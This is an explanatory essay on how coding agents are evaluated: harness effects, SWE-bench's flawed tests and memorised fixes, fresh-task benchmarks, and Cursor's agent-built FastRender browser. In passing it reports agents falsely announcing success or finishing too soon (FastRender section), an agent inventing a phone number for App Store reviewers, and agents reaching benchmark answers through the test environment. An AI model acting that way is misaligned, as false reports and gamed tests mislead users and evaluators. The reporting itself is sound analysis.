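# What AI Coding Agents Can Do in Planning, Software Design and Unfamiliar Problems

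## What planning, design and novelty mean for a coding agent

Coding agents are programs in which a large language model writes, runs and repairs software with little human help. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. A user describes a task in ordinary English, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and the agent works on the user's files until it has a result to return. Much of the disagreement about these systems concerns three abilities: planning a long piece of work, designing the structure of a program, and solving a problem whose solution the model cannot have seen. People use the words "planning", "design" and "novelty" loosely, so what a test of any of them measures depends on how its makers defined the word.

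### The agent loop and the harness

A language model predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from the tokens before it. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) points out that the model draws its tokens at random, so the same input can lead to different outputs, and that its parameters stay fixed during use, so it retains nothing from one conversation to the next. On its own, the model produces only text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies tools, instructions, memory and stopping rules. Usage varies a little, and *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that "harness" still has no single agreed definition.

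Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), OpenAI's own engineering account, describes the cycle. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request to run a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle ends when the model replies with a final message. The loop needs very little code. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built a small teaching agent, Ark, whose loop takes 18 lines of Python, including a cap on the number of rounds.

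*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a nine-step run in which an agent fixed a reported bug. The agent opened the file nanops.py, which contained the fault. It wrote a small test to reproduce the bug and ran it, edited the file, then wrote and ran a more thorough test. It edited the file again to cover unusual inputs, reran the test and submitted a fix that worked. An agent reads the error, forms a guess, edits the code and runs the tests, and on longer jobs it repeats this cycle hundreds of times.

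A long run can fill a model's context window, the limit on how much text it can take in at once. When that happens, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version. Ark sends the model only the four most recent steps, with a summary of which files the agent has read and which searches it has made. The harness therefore determines how much of the agent's earlier work the model can still see.

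The choice of harness also affects scores. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, collected leaderboard entries for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Its success rate ranged from 58.0% in one harness to 79.8% in another. The team works at Tessl, which has its own harness, and some of the spread may come from harnesses tuned to this test. Even so, a gap of more than 20 points with the same model means a score reflects both the model and the harness. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a harness update can likewise change an agent's behaviour while the model stays the same.

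### Planning and its traces

For a coding agent, planning means breaking work into parts, putting the parts in order, and revising that order when the facts change. The most visible record of planning is a task list. Codex gives the model a tool for writing and updating one, and a reader of the log can check whether the agent changed the list after a test failed. The edit history is a second record, which shows what the agent actually did first.

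A task list is different from a plan, though. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four models with and without a persistent task list, keeping the rest of the harness fixed. The list kept the weaker models' runs going long enough to attempt an edit, which raised success at extra cost. For the stronger models, it mostly cut redundant checking after the edit and left accuracy almost unchanged. The team stresses that the experiment isolates the written list, and a model without one may still plan in its reasoning. The tasks were also bug repairs and terminal jobs, which are far shorter than building a compiler.

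Liu and colleagues took the edit-history route on 21,120 runs. They labelled each action with a phase: navigate the code, reproduce the bug, patch it, validate the patch. They then scored how well each run matched the plan in its instructions. One component measures order:

order score = (length of the longest series of phases that first appear in the planned order) ÷ (number of phases in the plan)

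In one failed run, the agent started reproducing the bug at step 1, navigating the code at step 5, patching at step 8 and validating at step 10. Three of the four phases came in the planned order, so the run scored 3/4 for order. Runs that resolved the bug followed the plan more closely overall. Success fell when the experimenters deleted the plan from the instructions, and a poor plan hurt performance more than having no plan.

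These results show how well agents follow a plan that a human wrote. They are weaker evidence of whether an agent can make one, and the measure doesn't distinguish sensible changes to the plan from careless ones. For example, GPT-5 mini seemed to adapt its approach to the difficulty of the problem and usually skipped the reproduction phase, which lowers its score even if skipping it was sensible.

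### Software architecture and its traces

Software architecture covers the decisions that shape a program as a whole: how it is divided into parts, how those parts communicate, and what its main data structures are. A programmer who starts from nothing has to choose a language, divide the code into files, and decide how to represent the program's data and report errors. Anyone can see the results of these choices in the file structure, which might be one enormous file or many small ones, each with a clear purpose.

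The quality of a design shows more clearly later, when the program has to change. Suppose a shop program calculates an order's subtotal in two separate places. It works correctly until the rule for subtotals changes, and then someone must find and edit both copies. A better design would calculate the subtotal in one place. The two programs behave identically when delivered, so no test of behaviour can distinguish them at that point.

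For this reason, a passing score is weak evidence of good design. METR (2025), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, tested agents from early 2025 on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but that nobody could use as it stood, because of gaps in test coverage, formatting or general quality. Those agents are now old and the sample is small, but the gap between working code and acceptable code comes from the scoring method, so newer models do not remove it.

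Edit histories also give information about design, if one knows who asked for the edits. Valente had Codex write almost all of Ark. Of the project's 150 commits (saved sets of changes), 55 (about 37%) restructured existing code and about 13% added features. The design emerged from repeated correction under a human reviewer. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) instead settle the design with the agent before it starts, to avoid extensive rework afterwards. In both cases, a program may be well structured because of the person who gave the instructions.

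### How a benchmark is made, and how a demonstration differs

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic scoring rule. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), for example, the task source is a collection of 200 open-source programs. The team compiled each program, removed its source code and gave the agent only the working program and its user documentation. The agent must write new code that behaves the same way. The original program is the reference solution, the existing human-made work from which the task derives.

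It is also a test oracle, meaning it gives the correct output for any input. The team used it to build hidden tests, which score the result and which the agent never sees while it works. A task counts as fully resolved only if every hidden test passes. The agent has no internet access, and its budget, the limit on one attempt, is 1,000 steps and six hours. SWE-bench, another benchmark, instead takes bug reports from public projects and draws its hidden tests from the maintainers' own repair, so a solution may have to follow that repair's structure to pass.

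ArkBench is a ten-task benchmark that Valente had ChatGPT generate from his design rules to test Ark. Two failures on it show why some tests must stay hidden from the agent. In both cases, the agent's patch passed all the visible tests. One task was to reject invalid orders, and the agent raised the wrong kind of error for a customer record without an identifier. The other was to rename a function, and the agent changed the definition and the visible test but left another part of the program dependent on the old name.

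An agent's outputs vary from run to run, so the number of attempts matters as much as the tests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds from the chance that all *k* do. Benchmark reports have to state which figure they use. An agent that solves a task 75% of the time has a 98% chance of at least one success in three attempts, but only a 42% chance of succeeding in all three.

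The makers of a demonstration choose the task, the number of attempts and what to publish. If an agent has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, it has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts. A reader who sees only the success learns that the agent can do the task but not how often it fails. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, surveyed such projects, including a C compiler that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic built with Claude agents and a web browser built by Cursor's agents. They note that these projects often have a sample of one, that human help is hard to separate from the agent's contribution, and that the accounts often come only from the experimenters.

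They still defend the method, and their defence is strong for long tasks. The compiler cost about $20,000, too much to repeat hundreds of times, and a benchmark limited to cheap tasks would miss the ability altogether. Their own demonstration, in which an agent built an iPhone app and got it published in Apple's App Store, shows what good reporting adds. They disclose that a person intervened once, avoidably, after the agent lost track of stored credentials, and that the agent invented a telephone number for Apple's reviewers. They also report that about $25 of the $1,000 bill went on development and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had finished its review.

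### Five grades of novelty

"New" can mean several things in software. The table sorts tasks by what already exists when the agent starts.

| What already exists | Case | What the model may have met in training |
|---|---|---|
| The fix itself is public | SWE-bench: bugs that maintainers have already repaired | The bug report, the repair and its tests |
| The program is public; its source is withheld from the agent | ProgramBench | The withheld source code |
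| The specification is public; the implementation is new | The C compiler built by Claude agents | The rules of C and the source of other compilers |
| New requirements arrive on an existing codebase | ArkBench: add spreadsheet export to a small shop program | Similar features in other programs |
| Nobody has the answer | An open problem in mathematics | Related results and methods |

Novelty and difficulty vary separately. Ark solved all four of ArkBench's feature tasks with a small model, although the benchmark's shop program had never existed before. Rebuilding the video tool FFmpeg, one of the tasks in ProgramBench, is very hard even though its source has been public for years. A task's novelty also changes over time, because once somebody publishes a repair, the next model may train on it.

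### Contamination and memorisation

Contamination is the presence of a task or its solution in a model's training data. Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce training text, such as a program's source code, from memory. Contamination makes memorisation possible but does not guarantee it, since a model may have trained on a fix and still be unable to reproduce a line of it.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, looked for both on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task selection from SWE-bench. They first showed models each bug report piece by piece, without access to the code. Every model gave details that were not in the prompt on more than 65% of the tasks, and concrete parts of the repair or its tests on more than 18%. The team then disguised the projects by changing names throughout, so that "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite", while keeping the programs'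 behavior the same. Success rates fell by 6.0 to 11.2 percentage points for three models and by 14.4 for a fourth, which was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

One bug in Django, a widely used web framework, shows why the output alone cannot settle the matter. The agent produced the same patch with the familiar names in place and with them disguised, but it needed 37 actions in the first case and 217 in the second. Most of the extra effort went into navigating the code.

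The extra actions do not prove recall either. Misleading names would slow any reader, and a human who knows Django well also goes straight to the right file. Chen and colleagues checked whether the disguise itself makes tasks harder, using 110 tasks that appeared after the tested model's release. The success rate stayed at exactly 17.27% with the disguise, which suggests that it does not. But that is only about 19 solved tasks for one model, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

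Much of ordinary programming consists of recognising a familiar kind of problem and applying a known fix, so recalling patterns is part of solving problems. But an agent also needs to solve problems where the remembered fix does not work, and a correct patch for a familiar bug does not show whether it can.

Verbatim copying is easier to detect. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole codebases from a specification, compares an agent's code with the original in overlapping windows of 12 tokens:

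containment = |G ∩ R| ÷ |G|

Here *G* is the set of 12-token sequences in the agent's code and *R* is the set in the original. In September 2026, three models (Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8) exceeded 50% overlap on 24 to 30 tasks each, while eight others did so on none. Shared coding habits do not easily explain overlap that high. Low overlap is weaker evidence that a model did not recall the original, because it can reproduce a remembered algorithm or the layout of a whole program with different names, or in a different language, without repeating 12 tokens in a row.

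## SWE-bench: bug fixes whose answers were already public

SWE-bench has been the standard test of coding agents since late 2023. Its tasks are problems that the maintainers of public software projects had already solved, so a correct answer to each was online before any agent attempted it.

### How a bug report becomes a task

Most open-source developers work on GitHub, a site that hosts code. A user reports a problem in a post called an issue, and someone proposes a repair in a pull request, a set of changes that the maintainers can merge into the project. To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They selected the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after applying the rest of the pull request, and kept the 2,294 tasks in which at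 least one test went from failing to passing.

The agent receives the text of the issue and the whole project as it stood before the fix. The projects average 438,000 lines of code, while the reference solution changes about 33 lines in one or two files. The task counts as solved only if the agent's code passes every test in two hidden groups. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the original code and pass once the problem is fixed. "Pass-to-pass" tests pass both before and after the fix, so they catch a change that breaks something else.

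One short task comes from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user reported that the function kernS, which turns text into a mathematical expression, crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The issue included the input, the line that crashed and the error, which was that the program had used a variable called kern before giving it a value. An agent can search the project for kernS, find the path through the function on which kern never gets a value, edit the code and run the user's example. It then submits its changes as a patch, a file listing the lines to add and remove. The scoring program applies the patch and runs the older tests and the maintainers' test, which checks that kernS now returns 2*x/(x-1) for that input.

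### How 1,699 tasks became 500

The SymPy test is fair because it checks exactly what the user complained about, but many other tests are not. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user pointed out that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether he was missing something. The hidden test required the function to issue a warning in the exact words the maintainers had agreed on while discussing the pull request. The agent did not see that discussion.

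OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers screened 1,699 of the tasks for such faults. Three developers rated each task on how clearly the issue stated the problem and on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three raised a serious objection. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in total. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. OpenAI included as many long tasks as it could and chose the others at random, but the developers still estimated that only 45 of the 500 would take an experienced engineer more than an hour.

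### From 2% to 97%

In October 2023, Jimenez and colleagues reported that the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the full benchmark. A keyword search picked some files, and Claude 2 had to write the whole patch in one reply rather than work as an agent. In one setting, the search missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. When the team gave Claude 2 the right files, it solved 4.8%.

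In August 2024, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified using a harness called Agentless. It had solved 16% of the original SWE-bench, so changing the tasks alone doubled its score. OpenAI acknowledges that Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening removed impossible tasks.

On 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard run by Vals AI, an evaluation company. It solved 485 of the 500 tasks, or 97.0%. Models from DeepSeek and OpenAI scored above 96%.

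The task set and the harness both changed between these dates, so better models explain only part of the rise across the three figures. Vals AI's runs are easier to compare because nearly all of them use one simple harness that gives the model only a command line. In that harness, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 54.4% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.4% and Claude Opus 5 solved 97.0%. The improvement was greatest on long tasks. Opus 4.5 solved 40% of the 42 tasks rated at one to four hours, and Opus 5 solved 90%. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are already near the maximum.

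### The tests that reject correct repairs

By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best published score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were at fault, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82, had serious faults in their tests or description.

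In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the original fix that the issue never mentioned. For example, one pull request for Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, added a function called get_annotation. The hidden tests import that function by name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked work that the task description left out. One SymPy pull request fixed three issues, but the task described only one, so models that fixed it correctly still failed the tests for the other two.

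The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover 362 of its tasks.

### What the models could reproduce

The same audit tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorised answers. GPT-5 was given the full answer to each task and spent up to 15 turns trying different prompts to draw details out of the three models. OpenAI concludes that all three could reproduce either the original fix or exact details of the problem text "for certain tasks". It doesn't say how many tasks this covers for any model, and it chose which three examples to print, so the audit doesn't show how much of SWE-bench the models have memorised.

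One of the stronger examples comes from Gemini 3 Flash, which was given only a task's identifier and asked to recite the task. It produced a close version of the issue's title and the exact code change, which replaced the ending of a pattern that checks usernames in the web framework Django. This is hard to explain without memorisation.

Claude Opus 4.5 received the identifier of a task from Astropy, an astronomy library, and a description of what the relevant code did. It quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word. The fix was to delete those lines, so the model had recalled Astropy's source code as it stood before the fix. This shows that the model had trained on the project, but not whether it had seen the fix.

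GPT-5.2 received an identifier and half a sentence from a Django issue about logging in without a username. In the printed output, the model's two lines match the maintainers' fix but are in a different place, although OpenAI writes that it produced the exact fix. The maintainers' version first checks for a username under another field name and stops only if it finds none. GPT-5.2's version stops before that check, so it would reject users who log in through such a field.

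Other research, including the recall figures from Chen and colleagues in the previous section, supplies some of the missing rates. Their separate tests of each disguise also show that the models were more familiar with the project's names than with the wording of the issue. Rewording the issue left two models' scores unchanged and lowered a third's by 2.0 points, while renaming the project's files and functions lowered the same three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Liang and colleagues that models could recall file paths up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, but also up to 53% of the time for files outside it. Some of what looks like memory is therefore general familiarity with how programmers organise and name things.

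### The replacement that lasted five months

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. The same search for memorised answers had found fewer and milder cases there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix from memory.

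OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 suspect tasks, which OpenAI then had reviewed twice. In one review, agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks. In the other, five engineers judged each task independently of one another, which gave 249. OpenAI's estimate of "~30%" lies between the shares these two counts imply.

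OpenAI sells models that compete on this benchmark, so an outside check is useful. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post, audited the entire set and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's figure, but OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests are too weak. Some agents could also reach the answer through the test environment, and The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark for that reason.

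### Why the two faults pull in opposite directions

Contamination raises scores because a model that has already seen the fix has less to work out, while overly strict tests lower scores by rejecting correct fixes. If the two effects were independent, they might roughly cancel out, and a score could look right by accident.

Strict tests and memorized fixes are not independent problems, because a model that has memorized the fix is more likely to pass a strict test. OpenAI saw this in a Django task whose tests require a new setting called edit_only, which the issue does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1, so the model added one. An equally skilled model that had not memorized this would have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

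If 82 of the 500 tasks could not be solved from the issue alone, an agent without prior knowledge could score at most 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in Vals AI's run, so it must have solved at least 67 of the 82. One explanation is that it had memorized the repairs. The reviewers may also have judged some solvable tasks impossible, or a stronger model may be able to guess the expected name from the conventions of the surrounding code. The total score is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

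The best score on SWE-bench Pro is also higher than the share of its tasks that are sound. The score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but by OpenAI's two counts only 66% to 73% of the tasks are sound. Weak tests explain part of the gap. In 4.1% of the tasks by the agents' count, and 9.4% by the engineers', the tests check so little that an incomplete repair can pass, so bad tests can raise a score as well as lower it. Sometimes the issue also contains the solution. A 2024 study by Aleithan and colleagues, summarised in *Cross-Context Verification*, found the solution in the issue's text or comments for 32.67% of successful patches.

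Anthropic disputes that memorisation explains its models' progress. In a footnote quoted in ddxgz's *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, the company says that Claude Opus 4.7 still leads Opus 4.6 when the problems flagged by its memorisation screen are excluded. ddxgz points out that Anthropic did not say which problems those were, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation.

### What happens on fresh tasks

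A more direct check is to use bugs that maintainers fixed after the model's release, as Jimenez and colleagues suggested in 2023. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) automated this approach. Its system collects issues and merged repairs from GitHub, uses a language model to work out how to install each project, and keeps a task only if the maintainers' repair makes a failing test pass. The system produced 21,336 tasks from 3,468 projects, mostly for training models, and the team chose 294 of them for the first benchmark. The public leaderboard's set had grown to 860 tasks by June 2026, according to *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026).

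Models do score lower on fresh tasks, but the size of the gap varies a great deal.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Fresh tasks | Gap in points | Date of fresh tasks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.7% | 21.3% | 18.4 | March–April 2025 | Badertdinov and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 2.0 | March–April 2025 | Badertdinov and colleagues |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 74.2% | 54.6% | 19.6 | February 2026 | Vals AI; SWE-rebench |
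| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 65.3% | 12.9 | February 2026 | Vals AI; SWE-rebench |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 60.2% | 57.4% | 2.8 | February 2026 | Vals AI; SWE-rebench |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 17.3% | 29.5 | March 2026 | Chen and colleagues |

Contamination would produce gaps like these, but so would harder or more defective tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues compared seven models on both sets, and all seven did worse on the fresh one. OpenAI's developers had screened the tasks in Verified, but only a language model judged the fresh ones. When the team checked the model's verdicts on whether the tests were fair, it agreed with human reviewers only 67% of the time. The team acknowledges that some of its tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone, which would lower every model's score.

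The leaderboard's operators have since fixed part of this problem by telling the agent, for some tasks, the names of the functions that the tests will call. A correct repair to those tasks no longer fails because it uses a different name. Claude Opus 4.6 still scored 12.9 points lower on the leaderboard's February set than on Verified. However, the two scores came from different harnesses, and the February set has only 57 tasks. With a set that small, the choice of tasks alone gives the score a standard error of about six points, so the gap is only about two standard errors.

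The experiment by Chen and colleagues helps explain part of the largest gap, GPT-5.4-mini's fall from 46.8% on Verified to 17.3% on fresh tasks. Rewording the issues, changing names, reordering files and rewriting code together lowered its Verified score to 35.6% but left its score on the fresh tasks unchanged. Familiarity with these features therefore accounts for about 11 of the 29.5 points, and renaming alone lowered the score by 6.4 points. The other 18 points could come from harder tasks, faulty tasks or memorized details that these changes didn't alter.

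### What a high score still shows

The agents do more than recall published fixes. Given a written bug report, they can find the faulty code in a large project that looks unfamiliar and repair it without breaking the existing tests. With all the disguises in place, DeepSeek-v4-Flash still solved 66.8% of SWE-bench Verified, and the best models solved more than 60% of the February 2026 tasks on SWE-rebench. Two years earlier, the best agents solved about 20% of the original SWE-bench.

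However, the repairs are small and local. Vals AI lists 455 of the 500 tasks as less than an hour's work. In the SymPy task, the function, its file and its role in the library already existed, and the agent only had to make sure a variable had a value. Fresh tasks involve new bugs, but the agent still works within an existing project structure and from an issue that describes what is wrong.

The tests also measure only behaviour, so they cannot detect a poor design. Gorinova and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues of 456,000 pull requests that agents submitted to real projects, where acceptance rates ranged from 35% to 64%. Unlike SWE-bench scores, these rates partly reflect human judgement of whether a change belongs in the program. They are still an imperfect measure of quality, because maintainers also reject working code when they don't want the feature or have no time to review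 it.

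## The web browser built by Cursor's agents

In January 2026, Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools, reported that its agents had written a web browser, FastRender, starting from an empty project. In a SWE-bench task, by contrast, the agent makes a small repair to a finished project.

A browser turns text files into a picture. It parses a page's HTML into a tree of elements (the DOM), works out which CSS style rules apply to each element (the cascade), calculates where everything goes (layout) and paints the result. It also runs the page's JavaScript, which requires a second large program called a JavaScript engine. Public standards define all of this in detail.

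### From a million lines to "a working browser"

On 14 January, Cursor engineer Wilson Lin wrote in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents had run for close to a week and produced over 1 million lines of code in 1,000 files. He said that hundreds of agents worked at once with few conflicts, and that new agents could still make progress despite the size of the code. He showed the browser on video and linked to the code, but he gave no instructions for building the browser and did not say that it worked.

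Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, was less careful on X, where he put the code at "3M+ lines" and called the rendering engine "from-scratch", with HTML parsing, layout, text shaping and a custom JavaScript engine. A reader quoted him in a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, started by embedding-shape, a critic of the project. Truell also said that the browser "kind of works", Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune's *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*. By then his post had over 6 million views. The headline of The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems* ended with "a working browser".

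### Planners, workers and a judge

In Lin's arrangement, planner agents study the code and write tasks but do no coding. A planner whose area is too large starts sub-planners, each responsible for part of it, and these can start their own sub-planners. Each worker agent takes one task and works in its own copy of the project, with no contact with other workers. When it finishes, it sends the planner a note on what it did and what problems it found. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decides whether to start another.

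The programmer and blogger Simon Willison interviewed Lin for *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026). At the time, one machine was running 9 planners, with 111 tasks in progress and 232 finished. One planner was responsible for the speed of CSS selector matching, and one worker was repairing the file that records library versions. At its peak, the system ran about 2,000 agents, roughly 300 to a machine. The agents could check their work by consulting copies of the web standards, compiling the code, and comparing screenshots of pages with reference images.

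Lin explained in February, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, that several other arrangements had failed first. He began with a single agent running Claude Opus 4.5, which lost track of its plan and kept announcing success. He then started several agents by hand on separate parts of the plan. They produced more, but the result was hardly better because they could not communicate. Next, he gave agents equal status and a shared file in which each claimed its task. A lock stopped two agents from changing the file at once, but agents held it too long or failed to release it, and twenty agents did only as much work as one to three would have. Replacing the lock reduced the waiting, but the agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took on the hard parts of the browser.

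Giving the agents separate roles fixed that. A planner wrote the plan, an executor carried it out with the help of workers, and a judge decided whether to run another round. But each round lasted as long as its slowest worker, and the plan could not adjust to new problems until the next round. Lin then let the executor do the planning and dropped the judge. The executor now had to plan, research, start workers, merge their code and decide when to stop. It began to sleep at random, hand out too few tasks, do the work itself and declare the job finished too soon. Dividing the planning among planners and sub-planners solved this. (The January post lists the judge alongside sub-planners, but in the February account Lin dropped the judge before adding them.) Lin also tried an integrator, one agent that checked all finished work, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

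This history is useful evidence about how agents fail, but it is not a controlled experiment because Lin changed the models, prompts and harness together. He thinks the prompts mattered most. A planner asked for "many tasks" produced few, but its plans were much more ambitious when he asked for 20 to 100. The agents never worked out a good division of labour on their own, and Lin found one by trial and error.

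### The published code did not compile

Two days after Lin's post, the same critic, embedding-shapes (2026), reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that trying to build the browser produced 34 errors. None of the last 100 commits passed a compile check. Cursor had also merged recent changes that failed their automatic tests. It seemed to embedding-shapes that the browser had never compiled and that the agents had never run the compiler.

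Lin, writing on Hacker News as wilsonzlin, replied that the harness sometimes leaves the code in an incomplete state and had done so at the time of the post. He merged a newer version that compiled. The errors occurred because Lin had deliberately let agents commit small mistakes and relied on other agents to fix them soon afterwards. When he had required every commit to be correct, one typo could stop the whole system because workers left their own tasks to fix it.

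That explanation weakens the 100-commit test. At the peak rate of about 1,000 commits an hour, 100 commits cover about six minutes. With hundreds of agents each making an occasional error, some part of the code may be broken at almost any moment. The log in Willison's interview also shows agents running the compile check, at least in late January. But Lin thinks such a system needs a clean-up pass before release, and Cursor evidently published the code without one.

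It is still disputed whether the agents or people made the browser compile. embedding-shape took the changing author names on the commits as a sign that people had patched the code by hand, but the names could also change if the commits came from several machines. Lin credits the agents with "the vast majority" of the commits, so people may have made some of the rest.

Willison (2026) followed the new build instructions on 19 January and got a working browser window, as he describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a note with the same title as Lin's post. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign beside one of them. His own blog was legible, but one quotation mark was repeated several times. In the interview a few days later, pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN were usable but slow to appear. JavaScript was off because the agents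 had disabled the unfinished engine. Lin told Willison that the browser was a test for the harness and that he never meant people to use it.

### Which parts came from elsewhere

Readers of the code also objected to the words "from scratch". The project's list of dependencies included parts of Servo, a browser engine that Mozilla started, and some readers concluded that the agents had merely wrapped it. The table compares the parts Truell listed with the libraries that these readers and Willison identified, and with what Lin says the agents were developing.

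| Part of the browser | Existing code in the project | What the agents were developing |
|---|---|---|
| HTML parsing | Servo's HTML parser | The DOM |
| CSS cascade | Servo's CSS parser and selector matching | The cascade |
| Layout | Taffy, for the flexbox and grid methods | Inline, block and table layout |
| Text shaping | HarfBuzz | The text pipeline |
| Paint | Skia | The paint systems |
| JavaScript | QuickJS | A separate engine, unfinished in January |

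The charge that FastRender was only a wrapper is therefore wrong. Willison reached the same view because he saw faults on the screen that a finished engine would not have produced. Truell's description was also wrong, since HTML parsing and text shaping both relied on code that people had written earlier. A Hacker News reader quoted a reply, apparently from Lin, saying that even the agents' own JavaScript engine was developed inside a copy of an older personal parser project.

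wilsonzlin agreed that the agents could have written some of these parts themselves, and began removing the libraries. He suggested that a project might still count as "from scratch" if it uses only dependencies that other major browsers also use, such as HarfBuzz and Skia.

The agents had chosen almost all the libraries. One agent added QuickJS so it could keep working while others wrote the JavaScript engine, and noted that QuickJS should be removed later. Lin blames his instructions, which did not specify what the agents had to write themselves. The instructions for a later run listed the forbidden libraries, which solved the problem. But Lin had told the agents to build the browser from scratch, and a human engineer given that instruction would probably have asked before importing an HTML parser.

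### One person, one agent and 20,000 lines

embedding-shapes then built a browser too, one-agent-one-browser. The rules, as embedding-shape listed them, allowed three days and the operating system's own libraries, but no third-party Rust libraries (Rust being the language of both browsers). It had to run on Windows, macOS and X11, the window system common on Linux. One person directed one Codex agent, which worked from a file of requirements. The model was GPT-5.2, as embedding-shape, in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch in 20K LOC*, told a reader, and Cursor had credited the same model for FastRender. The result had about 20,000 lines, of which 6,000 were for Windows and macOS support.

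In *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, Willison (2026) opened his blog in a browser built by one person with one agent. He had tried the same site in FastRender. The smaller browser put everything in the right place, though one image was missing, and he found its code readable. He put FastRender at about 1.6 million lines, 80 times as many as the smaller browser. The extra code brought no visible advantage on that site, but one site is a thin basis for comparison, and FastRender's agents were also attempting a JavaScript engine and much else.

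FastRender's size is uncertain. Lin reported over 1 million lines of code, R&D World quotes 1.3 million in six days, Willison gives 1.6 million, and Truell gives over 3 million. The code kept growing, which may explain part of the difference. But Lin's figure covers 1,000 files and Truell's covers "thousands", so they probably counted different things, perhaps with and without tests or copied libraries.

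A line count rises when an agent copies a library, repeats a function or writes unused code, and it falls when someone simplifies the design. It can show that agents kept working on a project of a certain size, which was Lin's main interest, but it is a poor measure of how complete the browser is. The number of pages that display correctly would be a better measure.

The two browsers also changed Willison's forecast. Earlier in January he had predicted that someone would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029, helped by the existing test suites for web standards. The Decoder reported his "by 2029" as "2029 at the earliest". After trying FastRender, he wrote that he might have been "off by three years", although he did not expect such projects to compete with Chrome any time soon. After the smaller browser, he raised the prediction and expected a small team with AI assistance to produce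 a production-grade browser by 2029.

### A browser whose owner has never read the code

Ten months later, Senko Rašić (2026), in *AI is building me a web browser*, described a project with much less human direction than one-agent-one-browser. Claude had been building him a browser, SWB, since early October. Rašić tells Claude which sites should work, including the BBC, Wikipedia, GitHub and OpenStreetMap. He leaves all technical decisions to Claude, and answers "do whatever you recommend" when it asks him about one.

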